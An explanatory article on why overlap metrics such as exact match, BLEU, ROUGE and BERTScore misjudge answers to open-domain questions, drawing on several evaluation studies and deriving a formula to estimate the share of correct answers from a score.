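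Long answers caused the opposite error, in which automatic judges accepted wrong answers. Without examples, InstructGPT tended to write full statements with extra information, some of it invented. Asked "Who is Rose in the Fall season 2?", it made up a description of a mysterious woman connected to supernatural events. The human judges rejected 86 of its 301 answers, and the team found that 47 of those contained claims that no source supported. Of these 47, InstructGPT as a judge accepted 30, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

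These errors reversed a comparison. As a judge, InstructGPT scored its own answers at 77.1 percent without examples and 67.8 percent with them, although people preferred the version with examples. BEM reversed the order too. The three judges date from 2022 and 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models, but a judge that accepts different wording must also be able to reject fluent answers that are made up.

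### EVOUNA: more questions and a more lenient match

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, checked far more answers from fewer systems. Their dataset, EVOUNA, contains human judgements of five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. They excluded questions with malformed references or answers that change over time.

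Wang and colleagues used exact match for FiD, a search system that gives short answers. The other four systems write sentences, so their answers counted as matches if they contained a reference answer. The table gives both results in percent.

| System | Natural Questions: match | Natural Questions: people | TriviaQA: match | TriviaQA: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
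| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.45 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |

The gaps are 10 to 17 points on Natural Questions and 7 to 8 on TriviaQA, much smaller than InstructGPT's 59. Most of the difference comes from scoring by containment instead of exact match. The GPT-3.5 in this table is text-davinci-003, the same model that Kamalloo and colleagues call InstructGPT, and it again received only the question. Its exact match was 14.6 percent on the full 3,610 questions. Even if all of those matches fell among the 3,020 questions that Wang and colleagues kept, exact match there would be about 17 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for containment.

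Containment still missed between 20 and 24 percent of the four language models' correct answers on Natural Questions. It missed only about 10 percent on TriviaQA, likely because that dataset stores many alternative names with its answers. Wang and colleagues classified a sample of 100 matching errors for each system on Natural Questions. The most common cause was a partial answer for FiD (48 percent), such as "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci", and paraphrase for ChatGPT-4 (60 percent).

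In Wang and colleagues' main results, human judgments and the matching rules ordered only one of twenty pairs of systems differently. On Natural Questions, people rated ChatGPT-3.5 above FiD, but it scored lower than FiD under the matching rules. On TriviaQA, the two rankings were identical. The stricter rule for FiD did not cause the swap, because containment accepts everything that exact match accepts and could only have raised FiD's score. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that the rankings "diverge significantly", and another table in their paper gives human scores that conflict with those in the main results.

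This looks very different from the correlation of 0.23 on NQ-Open. Containment doesn't lower a score just because the answer is a sentence, and most of the five systems were far enough apart that an error of 10 or 15 points wouldn't change their order. Errors of that size would more easily misrank models with closer scores.

Human scores also depend on the judges' instructions. One question asks where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, with the reference "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 replied that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side, and the judges marked this wrong because it didn't name the city. Wang and colleagues also kept references with factual errors and counted misspelled answers as wrong. These rules may partly explain why people accepted 65.5 percent of GPT-3.5's answers in this study and 71.4 percent in the other.

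When Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge answers, it agreed with people less often as the answers grew longer. It agreed on 90 percent of answers with up to 35 tokens, but on only 40 percent of those with more than 175. In most of its errors, it rejected a correct answer.

### What carries over to BLEU and ROUGE

The word F1 results apply almost directly to ROUGE-1 F1. InstructGPT without examples would probably have averaged a ROUGE-1 F1 of about 0.28 on questions where people accepted 71 percent of its answers. ROUGE-1 recall is closer to containment, since both give a full score to a sentence that includes the whole reference. Neither study gives a figure that could substitute for BLEU.

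The same causes of mismatch affect BLEU and ROUGE, because they also compare wording. The table shows their scores for correct answers from the NQ-Open study, with the first wording as the reference. Exact match is zero for all six.

| Reference and answer | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1995"; "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| "1960"; "July 4, 1960" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
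| "between 1881 and 1885"; "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885" | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar"; "B. R. Ambedkar" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Camping World Stadium"; "Orlando, Florida" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Peking"; "Jicheng" (an earlier name for Beijing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit helps when a correct answer contains the reference or shares some of its words, but not when it uses a different name for the same thing. The wrong answer "Leeds, England" scored a BLEU-1 of 0.50 against "London, England", higher than any of these correct answers.

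The same thing happens with whole sentences. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second has the same meaning as the reference. On BLEU-1, the unrelated sentence gets 0.40 for sharing "people" and "like", and the paraphrase gets 0.25 for sharing "cars". ROUGE-1 F1 also ranks the unrelated sentence higher, at 0.44 to 0.25.

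### Low BLEU beside high similarity

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) used BLEU and ROUGE in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*. Their dataset, RECOM, consists of questions posted on the online forum AskReddit in September 2025. Four open models answered 11,515 of them without documents, after being told to use fewer than 50 words. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models, wrote the reference answers by summarising Reddit users' replies. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100.

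| Model | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 F1 | BERTScore F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.57 | 0.06 | 9.13 | 83.29 | 99.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.71 | 0.29 | 14.28 | 83.33 | 99.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.58 | 0.62 | 18.81 | 84.03 | 99.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.17 | 0.68 | 19.97 | 84.83 | 99.51 |

The last two columns compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. BERTScore matches each word or piece of a word with the most similar one in the other text, then calculates precision, recall and F1 from those similarities. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models preserved the meaning of the references while using almost entirely different words.

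The BLEU and ROUGE scores are low, but they would be low for good and bad answers alike. Asked "What's the strangest unsolved mystery?", Gemma2-9B named Amelia Earhart's disappearance. The reference describes what Reddit users had written about, including the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass and a missing TV remote. The reply is reasonable, but it has 15 words and the reference has 39, so BLEU's brevity penalty alone multiplies its score by 0.20.

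This example also shows why similarity is weak evidence of shared meaning. The reference doesn't mention Earhart, yet the cosine similarity is 99.52 percent. Krishnappa and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood the central idea of an unsolved mystery. But an answer can be on topic without being correct, and a false statement about Earhart might have scored just as high.

Cosine similarity can be high even for unrelated texts. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined four language models that represent each word or word piece as a list of 768 numbers, and found that between one and five of those numbers often dominate the cosine. If one number is very large in every list, all the lists point in nearly the same direction, whatever the texts mean.

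In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured the effect on whole sentences. Random pairs had an average similarity of 0.954 in RoBERTa-base and 0.996 in GPT-2. RECOM used a larger version of RoBERTa, whose average may differ, so 0.954 is only a rough guide, but it still makes 99 percent much less impressive than it sounds.

BERTScore has a similar problem. In the forum thread *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, "who are you" and "look at the dogs" get 0.86. According to the release notes on PyUp, a site that tracks software packages, RoBERTa models give good and bad examples very similar scores, even when BERTScore ranks them correctly. The package therefore offers a rescaled version, which sets a typical score for unrelated sentences to zero.

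In a worked example in PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, rescaling turns an F1 of 0.959 into 0.759, so a rescaled score of zero corresponds to a raw score of about 0.83. If RECOM used the same settings, its scores of 0.833 to 0.848 would become roughly 0.01 to 0.10.

Krishnappa and colleagues also used a model that classifies whether one text follows from another. It classified 3 to 9 percent of the answers as following from the reference and 4 to 7 percent as contradicting it. The other 86 to 90 percent did neither, which suggests that most answers were not paraphrases of the reference. These answers were not necessarily wrong, since many AskReddit questions ask for opinions or advice and have no single correct answer.

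No one judged whether the answers were correct, and Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't measure correctness. So RECOM can't show how many correct answers got low BLEU or ROUGE scores. Scoring each reply against the reference for a different question would at least have shown how much of the similarity came from the right content.

EVOUNA allows a direct test of similarity scores against human judgement. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its BERTScore was at least 0.5. On Natural Questions, this method accepted 52 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 4 percent for string matching, and rejected about as many correct answers as string matching did. A different threshold would change the balance between the two kinds of error. They also put the question in front of both the answer and the reference answer, which makes any two answers look more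 alike.

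## When overlap scores are too high, and when they work

Overlap scores can also be too high. "Leeds, England" and the sentence denying that One Direction are from London both got credit for words they share with the reference. A longer reference gives a wrong answer more words to match.

### How wrong answers earn marks

In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) tested a model that answers questions about plant descriptions. One question was "What is the color of the hairs on the underside of the leaflets?", and the reference answer was "The hairs are white." The first answer in the table is the model's, and a biodiversity expert gave it full marks for accuracy. The other answers are made up for comparison.

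| Answer | | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The underside of the leaflets is covered with semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs | right | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| The question, repeated word for word | no answer | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| The leaves are green | off the point | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The hairs are red | wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The hairs are not white | wrong | 0.80 | 0.89 |

On ROUGE-L, the right answer comes last, just below the repeated question.

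An overlap score can give "The leaves are green" half marks just for "the" and "are". Function words like these occur in nearly every English text, so they make up much of any overlap score. In an experiment in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020), leaving out the word "a" lowered BLEU by 53.8 percent. The experiment also used ROUGE and METEOR, an overlap score that also matches synonyms and word stems. Replacing "people", which matters much more to the meaning but is far rarer, lowered scores by less than 0.4 points on all three metrics.

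Repeating the question raises the overlap score when the reference is a full sentence on the same subject, because the two share words (here, "the hairs"), but not when the reference is only a name. For example, "Where are One Direction from?" shares no words with "London, England".

"The hairs are red" is a mistake the model could easily have made, since the same plant has red hairs on its stems. One wrong word lowers the score less when the reference is longer. If an answer copies a 20-word reference but gets one word in the middle wrong, its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.95 and its BLEU-4 is 0.86, even if the wrong word replaces the name or number that answers the question.

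*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports that changing a name or number in a translation, adding a negation or replacing a word with its opposite barely changes most metrics' scores, although human ratings change a lot. *REBEAL* (2026) compares clean human translations with deliberately damaged versions. On chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, versions with swapped names scored higher than the clean ones in 98 percent of segments, by 43 points on average. Such a large gain probably comes from the rest of the sentence matching the reference more closely, which far outweighed the wrong name.

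Negation is a milder problem when an answer with reversed meaning is compared with its clean version. In *REBEAL*, chrF almost never scored the reversed version higher, because the change itself loses a few matches. In the table, "The hairs are not white" would likewise score lower than "The hairs are white", but it still scores much higher than the expert-approved answer, which uses other words.

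### Random answers on ELI5

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) measured how high an answer can score without addressing the question. It used ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as how jellyfish function without brains. Each question has about twelve users' replies as references, and an answer's score is its highest against any of them. The table gives ROUGE-L multiplied by 100.

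| Answer | Validation questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer from the training set | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| New system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | not available |
| Closest pair of human answers | 26.2 | not available |

RAG and BART + DPR search Wikipedia and write an answer from what they find. RAG scored no better than randomly chosen answers to other questions, and on the validation questions both systems scored lower than an answer that just repeated the question. Krishna and colleagues' new system topped the public leaderboard and outscored the longest human answer by 3.2 points.

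People disagreed with that last result. Volunteers who saw both answers without knowing which was which preferred the human one in 68 percent of 203 ratings and the system's in 14 percent. They said both answers were often fluent, but one eventually drifted off topic.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the human answers because Reddit users can read earlier replies and may avoid repeating them, and because each human answer has one fewer reference to match. Neither point helps explain the score for random answers, which probably comes from function words, the forum's shared style, and a dozen chances per question to match a reference.

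Longer answers scored higher here, whereas extra length lowers scores when references are two words long. Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers to the first tenth, about 18 tokens, and ROUGE-L fell from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating that tenth until the answer was back to its original length raised the score only to 18.2. Extra text raises the score when it adds new words that a paragraph-long reference might contain.

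ELI5 is not officially a closed-book task, but the new system behaved as if it were. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the passages the system had retrieved with random ones, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and volunteers had no clear preference between the two sets of answers.

Wrong answers pass much less often when the references are short. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests closed-book answers from two chat-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. It counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 reaches 0.3, and compares the result with GPT-4o mini's judgment. ROUGE-L passed about 7 percent of Llama's wrong answers and 3 percent of Mistral's. Of the answers it rejected, 27 percent of Llama's and 37 percent of Mistral's were right. BLEU passed even fewer wrong answers, at most 2 percent, but 43 to 46 percent of the answers it rejected were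 right.

### Learning the style of the references

A model can also raise its score by learning to write like the references. In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-chat further on GenMedGPT-5k, 5,000 exchanges between patients and doctors that ChatGPT wrote from a database of diseases, so the references are synthetic too. They compared the model before and after this training, using overlap scores on 84 dialogues and GPT-4 ratings on 20. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 without being told which model had written it.

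| Measure | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.182 | 0.221 | 0.007 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.016 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.170 | 0.206 | 0.010 |
| METEOR | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4: accuracy | 2.80 | 2.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4: comprehensiveness | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4: helpfulness | 3.25 | 3.15 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4: relevance | 2.75 | 2.60 | 0.69 |

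All five overlap scores rose, while all four of GPT-4's ratings fell. Sun and colleagues call this a "profound disagreement", which is too strong. If the two models were equally good, differences in GPT-4's ratings at least this large would still occur 40 to 76 percent of the time (p-values of 0.40 to 0.76). Twenty dialogues are too few to tell whether the replies got slightly better or slightly worse, and no doctor or other person rated the replies.

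The study shows that overlap can rise without any visible gain in quality. BLEU increased by 549 percent, but only from almost zero to 2 on the 100-point scale. Some of the increase may come from format alone. In sample outputs, the original model sometimes goes on to write the patient's next lines as well as the doctor's, which adds words that a doctor's reply would not contain.

### An expert's view of botanical answers

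Nainia and colleagues write that high-scoring answers can still contain critical errors or omissions. They trained Llama models on 16,962 French question–answer pairs about plants and gave the model the plant's description with each question, so the task was not closed-book. One expert rated 100 answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and three other qualities.

Overlap scores correlated only weakly with the expert's accuracy ratings, at 0.22 for BLEU and 0.29 for ROUGE-L. BERTScore did little better, at 0.32.

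But the model made few mistakes for any metric to miss. Its accuracy ratings averaged 4.74 out of 5, so its 100 answers lost 26 points in total. If the ratings were whole numbers, at most 13 answers got a 3 or lower. Correlations also tend to be low when nearly all ratings are the same.

The expert gave all three examples in the paper 5 for accuracy, including the answer about white hairs, which had a BLEU of 1.7 out of 100. The closest example to a bad answer with a high overlap score is a list of plant organs with a ROUGE-L of 80, which omits the peduncle (the flower stalk) and got 4 for completeness. The review is therefore better evidence that good answers score low than that bad ones score high. The average ROUGE-L of 77 also understates how accurate the answers were.

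### BLEU as a training reward

The strongest evidence for overlap scores comes from long answers with good references. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' responses, and had other language models write reference responses. They then measured how often users preferred the response with the higher BLEU score. They excluded ties, so guessing would be right half the time.

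| How to pick the better response | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Take the longer one | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

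A reward model is a language model that developers train on human preferences to score responses. BLEU came within about three points of two strong ones. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6 percent for the larger reward model, which would make the gap smaller still.)

The references had to be good and of a suitable length. With a reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, BLEU did worse than choosing the longer response. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across reference writers, agreement fell as the difference in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78.

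BLEU can reward correct facts. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The response with the right figure, 6.1 billion, scored 0.18, and one that gave 6.955 billion scored 0.10. But the first also matched the reference's layout, and users' choices reflect layout and tone as well as truth. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where the same result can be written in many ways.

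Chang and colleagues then used BLEU to train models. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, BLEU scored them against a reference, and training made responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. They used 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model had scored lowest. The table gives averages over four tests of general helpfulness, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
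|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, basic chat training) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The BLEU reward clearly helped. But supervised fine-tuning on the same references did about as well for two of the models and better for the third, so the gains may come more from the references than from BLEU. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them. They rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the one trained with a reward model in 67.5 and 52.5 percent of cases. Those figures include ties, so they are weak support for equal quality.

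The scores depended heavily on the choice of prompts and references. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, which is below its score before training. With Gemini's long references, it averaged only 34.6 even after training on the hardest prompts.

Other researchers got worse results from BLEU. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. On five tests, the smaller model averaged 23.8 with a BLEU reward, 28.8 with a reward model and 26.7 with supervised fine-tuning. The larger model averaged 31.6, 37.3 and 36.3, respectively. The random choice of prompts may explain part of the shortfall. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that a method that trains models to reason before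 they reply beat the BLEU-trained Llama by about 13 points.

Jiang and colleagues were promoting their own method, which compares responses with only the keywords in the reference, about 15 percent of its words, and checks length and formatting separately. With this reward, the two models scored 31.1 and 39.8, well above their scores with BLEU. The result is consistent with the problem with function words, although the length and formatting checks also contributed to the reward.

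### When the errors cancel in a comparison

A score can be far from the true share of correct answers and still rank models correctly. Suppose right answers average a word F1 of 0.5 and wrong ones 0.1, whichever model writes them. A model that gets 70 percent of the questions right scores 0.38, and one that gets 50 percent right scores 0.30. Both scores are too low, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, but the better model still scores higher. A model that gets only 10 percent right scores 0.14, which is too high. The same metric can therefore understate good models and overstate bad ones, which matters for hard question sets, where most answers are wrong.

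The ranking can reverse if the models write in different styles. If the 70-percent model answers in full sentences, its right answers might average 0.25 and its wrong ones 0.05, for an overall score of 0.19. It would then rank well below the 50-percent model. This is roughly what happened to InstructGPT on NQ-Open. In the medical study, the model trained on the references' style had the advantage.

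Length bias can also distort comparisons between methods for detecting wrong answers. *The Illusion of Progress* tests methods that do this without a reference. One of them, eRank, uses a model's internal states, and its scores correlate strongly with answer length. When ROUGE-L was used to label Mistral's NQ-Open answers as right or wrong, eRank gave a wrong answer a more suspicious score than a right one 92.5 percent of the time. With GPT-4o mini's labels, this fell to 67.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Long answers fail ROUGE-L almost automatically when the reference is short, so a method that mostly flags long answers looks better than it is.

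Testing on more prompts removes only random error. Suppose people prefer one model's response on 60 percent of prompts, and BLEU scores the preferred response higher 74.2 percent of the time, with errors that favour neither model. The better model would then get the higher BLEU score on about 55 percent of prompts. It would take over 400 prompts to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence, compared with about 100 for human judges. But if BLEU's errors favour one model's style, a larger test only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

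## What a low score on a hard question set shows

A model's average overlap score can be low because it got most questions wrong, because its correct answers scored low, or both. The average alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but a reader who knows roughly what correct and wrong answers score on the metric can estimate how many answers were right.

### Score floor and score ceiling

Suppose a model answers a share q of the questions correctly, its correct answers score c on average, and its wrong answers score w. Out of 100 questions, the correct answers contribute 100 × q × c points in total and the wrong ones 100 × (1 − q) × w. Adding these and dividing by 100 gives the average score:

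S = q × c + (1 − q) × w

The score ceiling, c, is the average score the model would get if every answer were right, and the score floor, w, is the average if every answer were wrong. An ideal metric has a ceiling of 1 and a floor of 0, so the model's average score, S, equals the share of its answers that are right, q. Exact match has a floor of practically 0, but its ceiling can be very low. For InstructGPT, prompted without examples on NQ-Open, the ceiling was 0.177, so it scored only 12.6 percent on exact match even though 71.4 percent of its answers were correct.

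The formula works for any score averaged over questions, such as word F1 or ROUGE, but not for pooled BLEU, which is not an average.

In the human judgements that Adlakha and colleagues collected, correct answers had a mean word F1 of about 0.45 and wrong ones about 0.10. With these values, the scores are:

| Share of answers correct | Average word F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.24 |
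| 80% | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.45 |

A model that answers 80 percent of the questions correctly scores 0.38, which looks like failure. The scores for getting every question wrong and every question right differ by only 0.35, so going from 20 to 40 percent correct adds 0.07.

The formula also separates the causes of a low score. A score of 0.17 is 0.83 below a perfect score. Even with every answer right, the model would reach only the ceiling of 0.45, so the metric accounts for 0.55 of the shortfall, or about two thirds. The other 0.28 comes from wrong answers, which the model gave to four fifths of the questions.

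### Estimating the share of correct answers

Solving the formula for q gives:

q = (S − w) / (c − w)

For a score of 0.17 this gives 20 percent, as it should. When most answers are wrong, the estimate depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of 0.05 instead of 0.10, the same score would mean 30 percent correct, and with a floor of 0.15, only 7 percent. Changing the ceiling has much less effect: raising it by 0.05 gives 18 percent, and lowering it by 0.05 gives 23 percent.

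On a hard question set, knowing what wrong answers score is more important than knowing what right ones score. Evaluators can get a rough floor by scoring answers against the references for other questions, much as Krishna and colleagues did on ELI5. Real wrong answers probably score somewhat higher because they are about the right subject.

Floors and ceilings also differ between question sets. If the reference is "June 24, 1896", the wrong answer "June 12, 1896" gets a word F1 of 0.67, so a set with many dates has a high floor. Approximate numbers lower the ceiling. An evaluator might accept 8,333 for a reference of 8,282, but the answer scores zero because the two share no words.

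Ceilings also differ between models, so a model with fewer correct answers can score higher. With the same floor of 0.10, a hypothetical terse model with a ceiling of 0.90 scores 0.26 when 20 percent of its answers are correct. A hypothetical wordy model with a ceiling of 0.45 scores only 0.24 with 40 percent correct, and would need about 46 percent to match the terse model.

### Why the questions are hard

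Even an accurate share of correct answers needs interpreting, because question sets are hard for different reasons.

| Source of difficulty | Example | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | The year in which the Colombian municipality of Motavita was founded | The model can't recall facts that few documents mention. It may know common facts well. |
| Facts newer than the training data | The editor of a 2023 film, for a model trained on older text | The training text ended too early. |
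| Selection of questions that some model failed | SimpleQA, whose writers dropped questions that the test models didn't get wrong | The score partly reflects which models the question writers used. |
| No answer, or several | The distance between two cities, by road or by air | The model may have given another acceptable answer, or rightly declined. |
| Wrong references | A date on which two reputable websites disagree | Some correct answers count as wrong on any metric. |

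When a question has no answer, the best reply is to point that out. An overlap metric gives such a reply credit only if it shares wording with the reference answer, so someone has to read the replies to find out whether the model invented answers or correctly refused to answer.

Obscure questions alone can lower a score considerably. SimpleQA's questions are about more obscure things than TriviaQA's. People accepted 90 percent of ChatGPT-4's answers to TriviaQA, but the later GPT-4o got only 38.2 percent of SimpleQA right. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o knew less, and neither figure comes from an overlap score.

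A fact can be rare and still appear in a model's training text. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, built by Wei and colleagues, so most of the facts were probably in the models' training text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a closed-book set in which Wikipedia must support every answer. Its questions reflect the interests of many users and were selected because they were hard for models. A wrong answer on this set most likely means that the model failed to recall a fact that was in its training text.

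### Wiki2023: the same questions with and without the document

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested a model on facts mostly newer than its training data. They built their question set, Wiki2023, from Wikipedia articles in the category "2023". They kept the opening section of each article and had language models write questions and short answers from it, about five per article. The test questions come from 256 articles about films. For example, the reference answer to a question about who edited *Oppenheimer* is "Jennifer Lame".

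Jiang and colleagues tested Llama-2 in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, using five examples in the prompt to show the short format. They asked the questions closed-book, and then again with the article's opening section in the prompt. The table gives the results in percent. "Answer recall" is the paper's term for containment.

| | Exact match | Containment | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
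| 7B, closed-book | 9.5 | 10.0 | 21.2 |
| 7B, with the document | 72.2 | 75.4 | 91.5 |
| 70B, closed-book | 17.2 | 18.1 | 31.4 |
| 70B, with the document | 78.2 | 80.6 | 94.9 |

For each model size, the questions, references and metrics are the same with and without the document. If most correct answers scored low on these metrics, the scores would have stayed low with the document too. On ROUGE-L, the 7B model's score rises from 21.2 closed-book to 91.5 with the document. That leaves at most 8.5 points for the strictness of the metric and for mistakes the model makes even while reading the answer. On exact match, its score rises from 9.5 to 72.2.

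The answers that failed exact match also differed greatly between the two conditions. An exact match has a ROUGE-L of about 1, so the formula gives the failed answers an average of about 0.69 with the document and 0.13 without it. Most of the failures with the document were probably near misses, such as an extra word, while those without it shared almost nothing with the reference.

This comparison is imperfect because the document supplies the wording as well as the fact, so some of the recovered points may come from closed-book answers that were right but phrased differently. Answering in full sentences had little effect, since containment was only half a point above exact match, but alternative names and date formats could still have lowered the score. On NQ-Open, InstructGPT with examples matched a reference on 45 percent of its correct answers. If Llama-2 7B matched at the same rate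 here, its 9.5 percent would correspond to about 21 percent correct. Almost four fifths of its answers would still be wrong, so missing knowledge explains most of the low score either way.

Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison with computer-generated biographies, whose details a model could only guess. The 7B model's exact match rose from 2.9 percent without the biography to 95.2 percent with it, and its ROUGE-L rose from 11.0 to 95.6. The 11.0 is close to a direct measurement of the score floor, the ROUGE-L a model gets for short, well-formed guesses.

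The references suit the metrics unusually well here because a language model wrote them as short phrases taken from the article. Jiang and colleagues also collected 93 questions on the same films from real Google users. A version of the 7B model trained on the articles scored 21.5 percent on exact match and 30.1 percent on containment for these questions. Exact match misses more correct answers when the questions come from real users.

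### Facts in the training text that the model can't recall

"Missing knowledge" can also mean that the fact was in the training text but the model can't produce it when asked. Jiang and colleagues trained the 7B model on the test articles ten times, until it could predict their text almost perfectly. Its exact-match score rose from 9.5 to only 27.6 percent. Further training that included articles and question–answer pairs about other films brought it to 30.3 percent.

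Changing the order of training helped much more. The best version, which reached 48.1 percent, learned first from question–answer pairs about other films, then from those pairs together with their articles, and only then from the test articles. All these versions had trained on the text that contains the answers, yet their scores differed widely. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models benefit from learning how people ask for facts before learning the facts from dense prose, where a sentence such as "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" doesn't name the film.

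A low closed-book score shows that the model could not retrieve the facts when given only the question, though the training text may still have contained them.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA combines several kinds of difficulty in one question set. Wei and colleagues hired people to write questions whose answers would not change. Each question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models with later training data would have no advantage.

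The first trainer supplied an answer and a web page that supported it. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

The writers also saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the four answers was wrong, the writer had to start again with another question. This filter is fairly loose, since a question that three of the models answered correctly could pass. It also favours questions that models answer wrongly over ones they decline to answer, because a question that all four declined would not qualify.

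To check the reference answers, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third trainer. An LLM judge marked 56 of the trainer's answers wrong. Fifteen of these were grading errors, and 13 were the trainer's mistakes, such as giving only the year when the question asked for month and year. The remaining 28 were due to faults in the data, so Wei and colleagues put the dataset's error rate at around 3 percent. Some questions were ambiguous, and some had two correct answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

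An LLM judge also grades the models' answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades. In the formula, the ceiling is close to 1 and the floor close to 0, so a SimpleQA score is close to the share of correct answers. With the earlier ceiling of 0.45 and floor of 0.10, GPT-4o's 38.2 percent would become a word F1 of about 0.23.

### What happens when writers keep the questions that a model fails

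Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, with 45 of those in common. To make a harder test, someone keeps only the 40 questions that A got wrong. A now scores zero, and B scores 15 out of 40, or 37.5 percent. The two models were equally accurate on the full set, but B looks far better on the harder one, and both look worse than before.

SimpleQA's filter is milder, because it required only one wrong answer out of four and because models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Wei and colleagues checked for bias with Claude, whose answers the question writers never saw. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 percent right, so they concluded that SimpleQA is probably hard for frontier models in general. This is good evidence that the questions are difficult, but it can't show how much the filter lowered GPT-4o's score, because they didn't report scores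 on the discarded questions.

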